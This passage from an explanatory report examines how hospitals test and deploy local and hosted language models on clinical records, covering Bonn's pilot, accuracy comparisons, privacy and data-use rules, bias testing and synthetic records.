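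The system passed all its tests, and the monitor detected no outside connections during the pilot. The hospital can repeat the tests after each update, which helps catch accidental changes to firewall rules. Nowak and colleagues wrote the tests themselves, so passing them is weaker evidence than surviving an attack by outside experts. They published the code so other hospitals can reuse the design, including with smaller models on a single GPU.

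Isolation doesn't stop an employee with access to the chat database from looking up a neighbour, so the hospital also needs access controls and a deletion schedule. It also has to do without the misuse monitoring that providers of hosted models carry out.

### What Bonn's approvers asked for

Five parts of the hospital in Bonn had to agree before staff could enter real patient data. Judging by their demands, much of the work was organisational.

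| Approver | What it required or provided |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Provided the money and formal permission to run the system on clinical equipment |
| Data protection officer | A written assessment of the system, its data flows and its safeguards; deletion of chats after at most 30 days |
| Information security officer | A live audit and a separate document on the software, access controls and security measures |
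| Works council, which represents employees | No use of statistics to monitor staff; use of the system must be voluntary |
| Compliance department | Human oversight, clear information about AI-generated text, and a training course before anyone could log in |

The compliance department also had to determine the hospital's role under the EU's AI Act, which gives different duties to "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. It concluded that Bonn was a deployer, so the department's demands concerned training and oversight. The hospital enforced the training rule by allowing only people who had completed the course to log in.

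An American hospital wouldn't have a works council or follow the AI Act, but it would still need its HIPAA risk analysis.

### A week with 22 radiologists

The radiologists could use ten ready-made prompts whenever they thought one would help with their normal work. At the end of the week, they rated each prompt they had tried on a scale from 0 to 10. They also reported any "critical errors", meaning made-up information, omissions or false statements that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected.

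| Task | Radiologists who reported on it | Median rating for quality | Radiologists who saw a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating text | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Applying radiology guidelines | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for a patient | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Putting a CT report into a standard structure | 5 | 8.0 | 1 |
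| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Checking a report's content | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Drafting emails | 5 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Writing a report's conclusion | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks existing text than when it has to add something new. The results for writing conclusions support this, since that task requires judging which findings matter and what they mean together. Grammar correction needs no such judgement, and none of the 13 people who used it saw a critical error.

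The numbers are too small to rank most of the other tasks. Translation has the highest rating, but only two people rated it. One of five radiologists saw a critical error in a structured CT report, a slightly higher proportion than the three of 16 who saw one in a conclusion. The survey also counted radiologists who saw errors rather than reports that contained them, so it can't show how often the model made an error.

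Self-reporting is another weakness, because a busy doctor can miss an omission and no independent panel checked the model's answers. Seventeen of the 22 participants were still in training and may have been less likely than senior colleagues to notice subtle mistakes.

A good answer doesn't always save much time either. The radiologists saw great potential in using the model for diagnosis coding but estimated that it saved them a median of only 3.5 minutes. They had to check every code, which took almost as long as looking it up.

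By this standard, shortening Mrs Keller's discharge note is partly safe and partly risky. The note contains all the facts, but the model has to choose which to keep. If it drops the fall in her kidney function, the summary may read well and still mislead her family doctor.

#### Speed

The model usually took about three seconds to start answering and then produced about 25 tokens per second. At that rate, a half-page summary of 350 tokens takes 14 seconds. DeepSeek-R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which adds to the wait. If each of the engineer's 500 notes needed 1,000 tokens in all, the server would take about five and a half hours to process them one at a time.

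The radiologists gave speed a median rating of 7 out of 10, compared with 10 for stability. Nowak and colleagues attribute the lower speed rating to slow connections between the GPUs in their older server, since the model was too large to fit on one GPU. They suggest newer hardware or a smaller model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which can fit on one.

The pilot put little strain on the server. The busiest hour had 40 requests, and the server never handled more than two at once. The pilot therefore doesn't show how the system would perform with 10,000 employees.

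Experience elsewhere suggests that staff will use a local model if it is easy to access. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes one built into a hospital's record system. In a one-month pilot, 64% of 28 physicians used it daily, and 1,028 people used it after the hospital made it generally available. A local system at a German university hospital had 322 users, and 64 of the 91 who answered a survey rated its speed and reliability as moderately or extremely high. Even so, *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* concludes that a single university hospital can't match the computing power of companies such as OpenAI.

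### What the local route costs in accuracy

These figures don't show whether a hosted model would have done better on the same work. Researchers can only find that out by giving both kinds of model the same task, and their results range from no measurable gap to a large one.

Local models have done well at finding facts in notes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on notes from 100 patients at Stanford's clinic for interstitial lung disease. Each model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each note, such as whether the patient had been in hospital for breathing problems. Stanford had BAAs with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the researchers could send those companies real notes. They ran two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on a local machine.

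The larger local model got 97.5% of the answers right and the smaller one 97.0%. The best hosted model, OpenAI's o1, scored 97.3%, and three lung specialists averaged 96.2%. The differences between the leading models were not statistically significant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 90.6%.

This comparison somewhat favoured the local models. The researchers tested the hosted models in February and March 2025, but the local ones only after OpenAI released them that August. They had also refined the questions on GPT-4o, which may have disadvantaged Claude and Gemini. When several models score about 97%, the task may be too easy to distinguish them.

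*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B on a harder task, listing possible diagnoses for 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Llama listed the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4, and put it first in 41%, compared with 37% for GPT-4. With only 70 cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

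Llama might have seen some of the published cases in training, so the researchers added 22 that were published later. It did about as well on these, listing the correct diagnosis in 73% of them. But the GPT-4 results came from an earlier study, and GPT-4 had been out for more than a year when the researchers tested Llama. The study therefore shows that an open-weight model had caught up with an older model. The journal's cases are also carefully written summaries, unlike the messy records a hospital would enter.

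#### Where hosted models did better

*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested the two models on four altered copies of each of 256 radiology reports, with a different kind of error in each copy. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the 1,024 altered reports as containing an error, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 54.0%. The table gives the results for CT and MRI scans.

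| Error | Example | GPT-4.1, CT | Llama 3.3, CT | GPT-4.1, MRI | Llama 3.3, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place in the body | A lesion moves from the right side of the brain to the left | 81.7% | 67.3% | 49.0% | 33.7% |
| Physically impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 46.2% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 25.0% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | A stable cancer becomes "progressive" | 88.5% | 78.8% | 71.2% | 54.8% |
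| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent scan after normal findings | 72.1% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 67.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better in every row, but neither model was good enough to check reports alone. Both missed most of the impossible findings, which a radiologist would spot at once. Every report in the test contained an error, so the test didn't measure how often either model would flag a correct report.

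Hosted models also did better at answering patients' questions. For *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 questions that patients might ask after orthopaedic surgery. Four surgeons graded the answers from 0 to 1 without knowing which model had written each one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 0.949 and GPT-5 averaged 0.937. Of the two local models, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.873 and the Swiss model Apertus 70B scored 0.693. Nine of Apertus's 20 answers included content that at least one surgeon judged harmful.

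For the ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition, Jonker and colleagues compared hosted and open-weight models on 20 practice cases. The hosted models typically scored above 50 out of 100 at picking out the sentences in a note that help answer a question, and the open-weight models scored much lower. Some open-weight models scored zero because the scoring program couldn't read the format of their answers, which an engineer might be able to fix. The open-weight MedGemma 27B came close to the best hosted models on another task, linking each sentence of an answer to its source in the notes, with an average score of 81.0. The team entered only hosted models in the final round, so its open-weight models have no official scores.

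Two studies of radiology reports suggest that extra training can close the gap between open-weight and hosted models on a narrow task. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, open-weight models did worse than GPT-5.3 Chat at recognising negative statements, such as "no sign of pneumonia". But *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports that a small open-weight model matched a leading hosted one at picking out specific details after further training for that task. The training needed only one 24 GB consumer GPU.

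#### When the hospital can run only small models

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) describes how Lausanne University Hospital tested six open-weight models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on its three old GPUs. The models performed several tasks based on the hospital's own French records. In the easiest task, the researchers hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur in long discharge letters and asked what colour it was. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false answers.

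The models did much worse on real clinical tasks. On the same measure, none scored above 35 at finding side effects of cancer drugs in discharge letters. Clinicians generally rated the models' diagnoses, treatment plans and patient-friendly letters between "dissatisfied" and "neutral". Translation into English went better. None of Mistral Small's 20 letters contained invented content, but 11 of those from Meditron3-Phi4, a medical model, did.

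The models also scored poorly at summarizing discharge letters, the task closest to the engineer's. The best model got 0.169 out of 1. However, this score mainly measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text, so a correct summary in different words can score badly. The clinicians had no time to grade these summaries. The result is a reason for the engineer to be cautious with small models, but the two doctors' grades will be much better evidence.

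Lausanne didn't test a hosted model, so its results don't show how much accuracy the hospital lost by staying local. But running locally doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The best of the six models scored about 34 at finding names, dates and other identifying details, while a much smaller language model, also run locally, scored 94 after the hospital trained it on about 3,000 of its own documents.

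### Is the gap due to size or to open weights?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't make its answers worse. If OpenAI released the weights of GPT-4.1, a hospital whose server had enough memory could run the model there and get much the same answers. When an open-weight model does worse than a hosted one, the cause must be something else, such as its size, age, training or the compression needed to fit it in the server's memory.

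All 14 models in the Finnish study had open weights. Google's Gemma 3 answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with 4 billion parameters and 92.7% with 27 billion. This 20-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 on radiology errors. A hospital that replaces a hosted model with a very small local one may therefore blame open weights for a drop in accuracy caused by the model's smaller size.

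Size mattered much less among the larger models. Qwen3 30B scored 95.1%, against 95.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. At Stanford, gpt-oss-120b was only half a point ahead of gpt-oss-20b on the yes-or-no questions. When Chen and colleagues asked the two models to choose between types of lung disease, the larger one scored 91.1%, against 88.0% for the smaller, and gave more consistent answers when they repeated the question.

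How a model was trained can matter more than its size. Qwen3 4B scored 91.1% on the Finnish records, well ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, which has twice as many parameters. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored only 50.4%. Special training for medicine or Finnish gave no consistent advantage. In Zurich, Lanter and colleagues found a larger gap between the two local models than between the better one and GPT-5.

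The gap in radiology errors is harder to explain. Weak hospital hardware can't be the cause, because Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues used Llama through an outside company's API, which ran it at 16 bits without compression. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large GPT-4.1 is, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its lead came from size and how much from better training.

Buckley and colleagues' result fits the same pattern, since the open-weight model that performed about as well as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, was very large. At 16 bits, it needs 810 GB of memory for its weights alone. Bonn could run it only in compressed form, and a clinic with one GPU couldn't run it at all.

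Even an accurate local model can make clinically significant errors. An oncologist reviewed the answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong for Llama 3.1 70B, the best model in the Finnish study, and found such errors in 48 of the 1,664. In 16 cases, the model made a clinically significant error on one wording of a question but answered another wording correctly. The study didn't include a hosted model, so there is no way to tell whether GPT or Claude would have made fewer of these errors.

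### How far behind are open-weight models in general?

Tests outside medicine are more current. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

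The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag with its own index, averaging four months since January 2026. It compares the difference in ability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A hospital may face a lag longer than these averages. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may raise some models' scores. A hospital's discharge notes are more like a private test, because no developer should have seen them.

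The best open-weight models are very large. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights need 550 GB even at four bits per parameter. Bonn's server could barely hold them, with 90 GB left for working memory. A hospital with a single 24 GB GPU would have to use a smaller model such as Qwen3 30B, which is much less capable.

Hospitals also take time to install and approve a model. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind hosted models when it came out in January 2025. By the time Bonn's radiologists tried it that July, hosted models had been at the same level for about ten months.

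Newer models have superseded both the hosted models in the clinical comparisons above (GPT-4, GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.3 Chat and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and the open-weight ones (Llama 3, gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1). Hosted and open-weight models have both improved, so the gap on a given clinical task may now be wider or narrower than the studies found.

A hospital can still download gpt-oss-120b and expect it to do about as well on similar lung notes as it did at Stanford, because the weights haven't changed. If 97.5% accuracy is enough for the job, the model remains suitable even after a better hosted one is released. GPT-4.1's lead over Llama 3.3 is a much poorer guide to choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the engineer would have to test those two on the hospital's own notes.

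## Testing models on protected records, and which models go untested

A hospital choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to find a published test of both on real discharge notes. Researchers who hold private patient records often run only small open-weight models on them, and test the strongest hosted models on public datasets, synthetic records or exam questions. Hospitals then have scores for both kinds of model but can't compare them fairly, because the scores come from different data.

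### How many studies use real records?

Most tests of medical AI don't use patients' records. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| What the study used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
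| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues found that only 5% of 519 studies used real patient data, according to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. Researchers may be using real data more often now, but the two reviews may also have defined it differently. In eye medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 45 of 187 studies used real patient data. Another 48 gave too little detail to tell.

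Privacy law only partly explains why models are tested on exam questions instead of real notes. Exam questions are also free and come with an answer key, while someone has to read and grade real notes.

Privacy rules also don't entirely keep hosted models away from private records. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 464 studies that used patient data from outside public datasets. ChatGPT appeared in 73.5% of them and Llama in 15.9%. How the data reached the model is often unclear, because 188 studies didn't report where the model ran and 178 didn't report whether they protected patients' information. Some of these teams may have had a BAA or removed identifiers without mentioning it.

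The effect of privacy concerns is easier to see in a study that explains its choices.

### The patient-message study

American patients often write to their doctors through an online portal, and hospitals would like AI to draft the replies. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tested AI drafting in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using messages from a large academic hospital in the United States. They built three test sets, two private and one public.

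| Test set | Patients' messages | Replies used as the standard | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, careful replies | 300 real | Written for the study by four paid clinicians | Three local models |
| Private, everyday replies | 300 real | Sent at the time by 196 clinicians | Three local models |
| Public | 100 semi-synthetic | Written for the study by three clinicians | The same three, plus Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS |

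The local models, each with about 8 billion parameters, were Llama 3, Qwen3 and Aloe (a medical version of Llama). For the public set, the team generated new messages from de-identified real ones and paired them with de-identified summaries of real patients' charts.

The study scored each draft by how much editing it would save. A judge model compared the draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. A score of 1 means the draft needs no editing, and 0.25 means it saves roughly 25% of the editing. The judge was itself a small Llama model, so the team could run it on the same secure server as the private messages.

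| Who wrote the draft | Score on real messages with careful replies | Score on semi-synthetic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Local models with plain instructions, average | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Local models after the study's own training method, average | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with plain instructions | Not tested | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions | Not tested | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | Not tested | 0.24 |

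The best single local model, a version of Qwen3, scored 0.25 on the public set, almost the same as Gemini. A hospital can't tell from this result whether a small model trained on its own messages would answer real ones as well as a leading hosted model. The local models scored lower on real messages, and the study doesn't show how Gemini would have done on them. Gemini's score might have dropped just as far, or it might have held up better on real patients' writing. The local models might also have outscored Gemini, because they had trained on 144,000 of the hospital's past conversations.

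Even the local models' drop is hard to interpret. The clinicians' replies averaged 53 words in the private set and 70 in the public one, and different clinicians wrote the replies in each set. Either difference could have affected the scores.

Seegmiller and colleagues gave the hosted models only plain or detailed instructions, but they also tested the local models with past conversations as examples and with extra training. Giving Gemini the same examples would presumably have meant sending real patients' messages to Google.

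Seegmiller and colleagues used proprietary models only on the semi-synthetic set because, they explain, real patient data calls for "extreme caution." They don't cite a law that forbade using those models on the real messages. HIPAA could have allowed them to test Gemini on those messages with a business associate agreement (BAA) and the right research approval. They don't say whether the hospital had such an agreement, so caution, a missing agreement or both may explain why they didn't run that test.

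Privacy doesn't explain the testing gap for GPT-OSS. The study groups it with the commercial models, but OpenAI publishes its weights, so the team could have run it on the secure server if the hardware was powerful enough.

### Which models researchers have tested on which records

The largest local test on hospital records covered here included no hosted models. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open-weight models on 4,060 pathology and radiology reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic. The models had to pick out details such as a tumour's type and location.

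The team judged the results without a hosted model by measuring how often human experts agreed with one another. On melanoma reports the best model scored 0.81, against 0.76 for the experts, and on brain scans it scored 0.85, against 0.88. If a local model already matches the experts, a hosted one has little room to do better. But the comparison slightly favours the models, because the team scored them against the experts' final agreed answers and scored the experts against each other.

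Other researchers have found ways to test hosted models on real records. The Stanford lung study relied on BAAs. Also at Stanford, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested hosted and open-weight models for *MedHELM* on a HIPAA-compliant computer cluster. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a test of GPT-4 inside a secure environment run by a group of London hospitals. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) compared two of Google's Gemini models with five open-weight models on de-identified pathology reports.

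Research archives are another source of real clinical notes. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* (Naemi and Sahafi, 2025) tested 16 models on summarising 30,000 notes from MIMIC, a widely used archive of de-identified hospital records.

Researchers can alter real records or invent new ones to avoid testing models on the originals. For *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, a Dutch physician rewrote 30 real discharge letters by hand, changing dates, test results and some diagnoses, and a senior colleague checked them. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions and tested ten models on the patients' charts.

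*OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 open-weight models on 326,100 exam questions from 93 datasets. Almost all the questions (99.9%) were in Chinese. It left out hosted models on the grounds that they "fundamentally conflict" with privacy laws such as HIPAA and the GDPR. That overstates what these laws prohibit, and the test contained no patient records. The exclusion makes sense for a hospital that has already decided to run its model locally, but a hospital that is still deciding can't tell from the results how much performance it would give up by choosing a local model.

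The grid below also includes studies from earlier sections.

| Data | Open-weight models | Hosted commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's own records | The Bonn, Lausanne, Finnish and Stanford lung studies; Spaanderman and colleagues; Seegmiller and colleagues; Hart and Bergamaschi; Bedi and colleagues | The Stanford lung study; Hart and Bergamaschi; Bedi and colleagues; *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* |
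| A research archive | Naemi and Sahafi; Jonker and colleagues; Bedi and colleagues | Naemi and Sahafi; Jonker and colleagues; Bedi and colleagues |
| Synthetic or altered records | Seegmiller and colleagues; Hart and Bergamaschi; Park and colleagues | Seegmiller and colleagues; Hart and Bergamaschi; Park and colleagues; *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* |
| Exam questions or published cases | Bi and colleagues; Buckley and colleagues; Bedi and colleagues | Buckley and colleagues; Bedi and colleagues |

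Every cell has at least two studies, so no combination is impossible. The models' ages show the pattern more clearly. The hosted models in the top row include GPT-4, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Park and colleagues tested the newer GPT 5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, but only on fictional patients. None of these studies tested a Claude Fable model.

### How a contract restricts the MIMIC records

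The MIMIC dataset comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One part of it, MIMIC-IV-Note, has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients. Researchers who don't work at a hospital can get access through PhysioNet, the website that distributes the data, if they sign its data use agreement.

Because the notes are de-identified, the obstacle to using a hosted model is PhysioNet's data use agreement, not HIPAA. The agreement forbids researchers to share access with third parties, and PhysioNet says this includes sending the data through an API. Signing a business associate agreement (BAA) with the model provider doesn't release researchers from their obligations to PhysioNet.

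PhysioNet's advice has become stricter. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told researchers not to use ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, but suggested four alternatives:

- Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, if the researcher opted out of human review;
- Amazon Bedrock;
- Google's Gemini, through Google Cloud;
- Anthropic's Claude.

The notice is dated April 2023, but Google didn't launch Gemini until that December, so PhysioNet must have edited the list later.

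PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025) strongly recommends local models and endorses no service. Researchers who use a cloud service must verify that the provider doesn't retain the data, train on it or let people review it. PhysioNet warns that even services advertised as "zero data retention" may not meet these requirements because of logging or caching, and says researchers shouldn't use a service if they can't fully verify the provider's practices.

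These conditions are hard to meet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions to ZDR, so a strict reader of the notice might reject both. Claude Fable 5.2 clearly fails because it retains data for 30 days by default. A researcher therefore can't send it a MIMIC note with the patient's name removed, even though a hospital with a BAA can send it a note with the name included.

The notice is also ambiguous, because it says that the agreement prohibits sending data through APIs but then sets conditions for using them. Naemi and Sahafi used online APIs for OpenAI's models and the largest DeepSeek-R1, and ran the other models on their own server. Their paper, published in November 2025, doesn't discuss retention settings or the data use agreement. They may have met PhysioNet's conditions, but a reader who wants to repeat the test can't learn from the paper how to meet them.

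GPT-4o cost a reported 1.5 cents per note, or about $450 for all 30,000, so price was not much of an obstacle. For a researcher with MIMIC access, the difficult part is establishing that using the service is allowed.

### Testing for bias

A model that summarises most patients' notes well may still do worse for some groups. Testers need to know each patient's group to check this, and privacy rules can make that information harder to get or use.

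Suppose the Porto hospital wants to check whether its models leave out complaints of pain more often for patients from ethnic minorities. The GDPR gives ethnic origin the same special protection as health data, so the hospital needs an Article 9 exception to use it. If it never recorded ethnicity, it would have to collect that data to run the test. Ethnicity isn't on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, so an American hospital can usually keep it in de-identified notes.

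Small samples are a problem in both countries. If 5% of the 500 patients belong to a group, the doctors have only 25 notes from that group to grade. One model might make serious errors in two of those notes (8%) and another in four (16%), but that difference could easily be chance. HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule doesn't stop the hospital from using more notes, but the engineer has to explain why a bias test needs them.

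Privacy precautions can also prevent researchers from testing how models treat whole groups of patients. Seegmiller and colleagues excluded patients under 18 to protect privacy, so their results don't show how well the models answer messages about children. MIMIC's editors remove each note's social history section, where doctors usually record details such as housing, work and alcohol use. Researchers therefore can't use those notes to check whether a model treats patients differently when that section lists them as homeless.

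The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a limited exception for bias testing. Article 10 allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to process specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also control access, record why it needed the data, keep the data from other parties and delete it afterwards.

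The 2024 exception might not help the Porto hospital. It covers providers of high-risk systems, but Bonn's compliance department decided that a hospital running someone else's model was a deployer, and a tool that shortens notes may not count as high-risk. Even if the exception applied, the rule against giving other parties access would make it risky to send the data to a hosted model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, so the hospital should check the current text. It could also look for a legal ground in the GDPR itself, such as the research exception.

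Testers can avoid some of these problems by writing a fictional note and changing only the patient's ethnicity. If the summary changes, the model is reacting to the label. But this method can't detect bias that starts with the doctors. If doctors describe some patients' pain more dismissively, a model may repeat that in its summaries, and only tests on real notes would show it.

Privacy law probably isn't the main reason bias testing is rare. Most of the 519 studies in Bedi and colleagues' earlier review used no real patient data, but only 15.8% of all 519 assessed fairness. Researchers could have run the fictional-note test without legal difficulty.

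### Testing inside a hospital's secure systems

*MedHELM* shows how much a hospital can test once it has the right contracts and computers. It combines 35 benchmarks, covering tasks from writing notes to scheduling appointments. Fourteen are public, seven require approval, and fourteen are private, many of them built from Stanford's records. The team ran all 35 on nine models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

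Neither open-weight nor proprietary models did consistently better. DeepSeek-R1, which is open-weight, won 66% of its head-to-head comparisons, slightly ahead of OpenAI's proprietary o3-mini at 64%. Llama 3.3 70B, also open-weight, won only 30%, but Google's proprietary Gemini 1.5 Pro did even worse. A hospital that had seen only exam scores, or only results for local models, would have missed some of these findings.

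Few hospitals could copy the approach. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running all nine models once costs up to $11,739, not counting the work of dozens of clinicians and engineers. Outsiders can see the scores on the private benchmarks but can't inspect the records behind them. The scores also reflect Stanford's patients and its way of writing notes.

*MedHELM* used three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, to grade long answers. If the hospital's engineer used a hosted model to grade answers in place of the two doctors, that model's provider would need a BAA too.

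The London test of GPT-4 took place in a secure data environment, a closed system similar to those planned for the European Health Data Space. It used records from 52 hospital stays, chosen to cover a range of specialties and patients. The team used 43 of these to develop its instructions for the model, which left nine for the final test. The test showed that a hosted model can work inside such a system, but nine cases are too few to measure how often the model makes rare, dangerous mistakes.

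A larger test is possible when the tool is already part of the hospital's record system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 AI-written summaries with doctors' summaries, without knowing which were which. The two reviewers for each case both trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the AI summaries. The AI's total scores were no worse than the doctors', so a test that reported only an average score would have hidden those nine rejections.

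### Sending the test to the records

Researchers can also use federated evaluation, in which they send the test program to each hospital instead of collecting its records. Each hospital runs the same models on its own notes and returns only the scores. Ten hospitals with 500 notes each could produce results on 5,000 notes without sharing any of them, and the larger total would also help with the small samples in bias tests.

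Open-weight models are well suited to evaluations across several hospitals, because every hospital can download the same file. Hosted models are harder to include, because each hospital needs its own business associate agreement, and one hospital's contract may cover a model that another's excludes. If only large hospitals can include the hosted models, the final comparison will be based mostly on large hospitals' patients.

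Differences between sites can also affect the scores. Spaanderman and colleagues ran the models on different hardware and software for the Czech reports than for the Dutch and British ones. Nine people labelled the Czech reports, while one or two labelled the others. When a model does worse at one hospital, the cause may be the patients, the language, the hardware or software, or the labellers. The coordinating team can't read the records to find out which, because this kind of testing is meant to keep them in the hospital.

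The returned scores need some protection too. If a hospital reports results for a group of two patients with a rare disease, someone who knows one of them might learn something about the other. Hospitals can set a minimum group size, but that leaves the smallest groups out of bias tests.

### Do scores on synthetic records predict scores on real ones?

Synthetic records avoid most of these difficulties because anyone can send a fictional patient's chart to any model. But they are useful for choosing a model only if the results also hold for real patients.

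The most direct evidence comes from Hart and Bergamaschi, who tested how well seven models could find details in breast cancer pathology reports, first in 864 short synthetic cases and then in 90 real reports.

| Model | Details found in synthetic cases | Details found in real reports | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
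| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

Hart and Bergamaschi report larger drops than the table shows, of 11 to 32 points. They compare results on the real cases with overall accuracy on the synthetic ones, which also credits a model for leaving absent details blank. The table uses the same measure for real and synthetic cases.

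The models ranked in the same order on synthetic cases as on real reports, but they all scored much higher on the synthetic cases. The gap between the best and worst models was also smaller, at less than eight points on synthetic cases compared with almost 26 on real reports. A hospital that saw only the synthetic scores might have chosen Llama 3.3 because it could run the model locally and 90% seemed good enough, but Llama missed more than a third of the details in real reports.

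In the patient-message study, subtracting the local models' loss from Gemini's score could give a badly wrong estimate of how Gemini would score on real messages, because Hart and Bergamaschi's models lost very different amounts.

Their synthetic cases were short fragments designed to test particular fields, so more realistic records might predict better. *Synthetic Hospital* attempts this with fictional patients who have several hospital visits over months or years, with notes, test results and lists of medicines. Ten physicians each looked at five synthetic and five real charts and identified them correctly 53% of the time, about as well as guessing. Before the test, the team had put the real charts into the same format as the synthetic ones and removed sections found in only one set. The result suggests that the medical content is believable, but not that the charts look like any hospital's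 actual notes.

A synthetic chart can be believable and still be easier for a model than a real one. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't deliberately introduce gaps, contradictions or documentation errors, which are common in real records. In their main experiments, they didn't test whether the ten models would get similar scores on real charts.

The records may also favour Kimi 2.5, which wrote the patients' stories. A version of that model got the best score for listing their diagnoses, 0.73 against 0.70 for GPT 5.3. The team set the correct diagnoses before Kimi wrote the stories, which limits any advantage. But a model may still do better on text in its own style, and the lead is small enough that this could affect the ranking.

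Other studies use synthetic notes to train models. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) used language models to reword real MIMIC notes, then compared prediction models trained and tested on the reworded notes with models trained and tested on the originals. It deliberately avoided training on one kind of note and testing on the other, so it can't show whether success on synthetic notes carries over to real ones.

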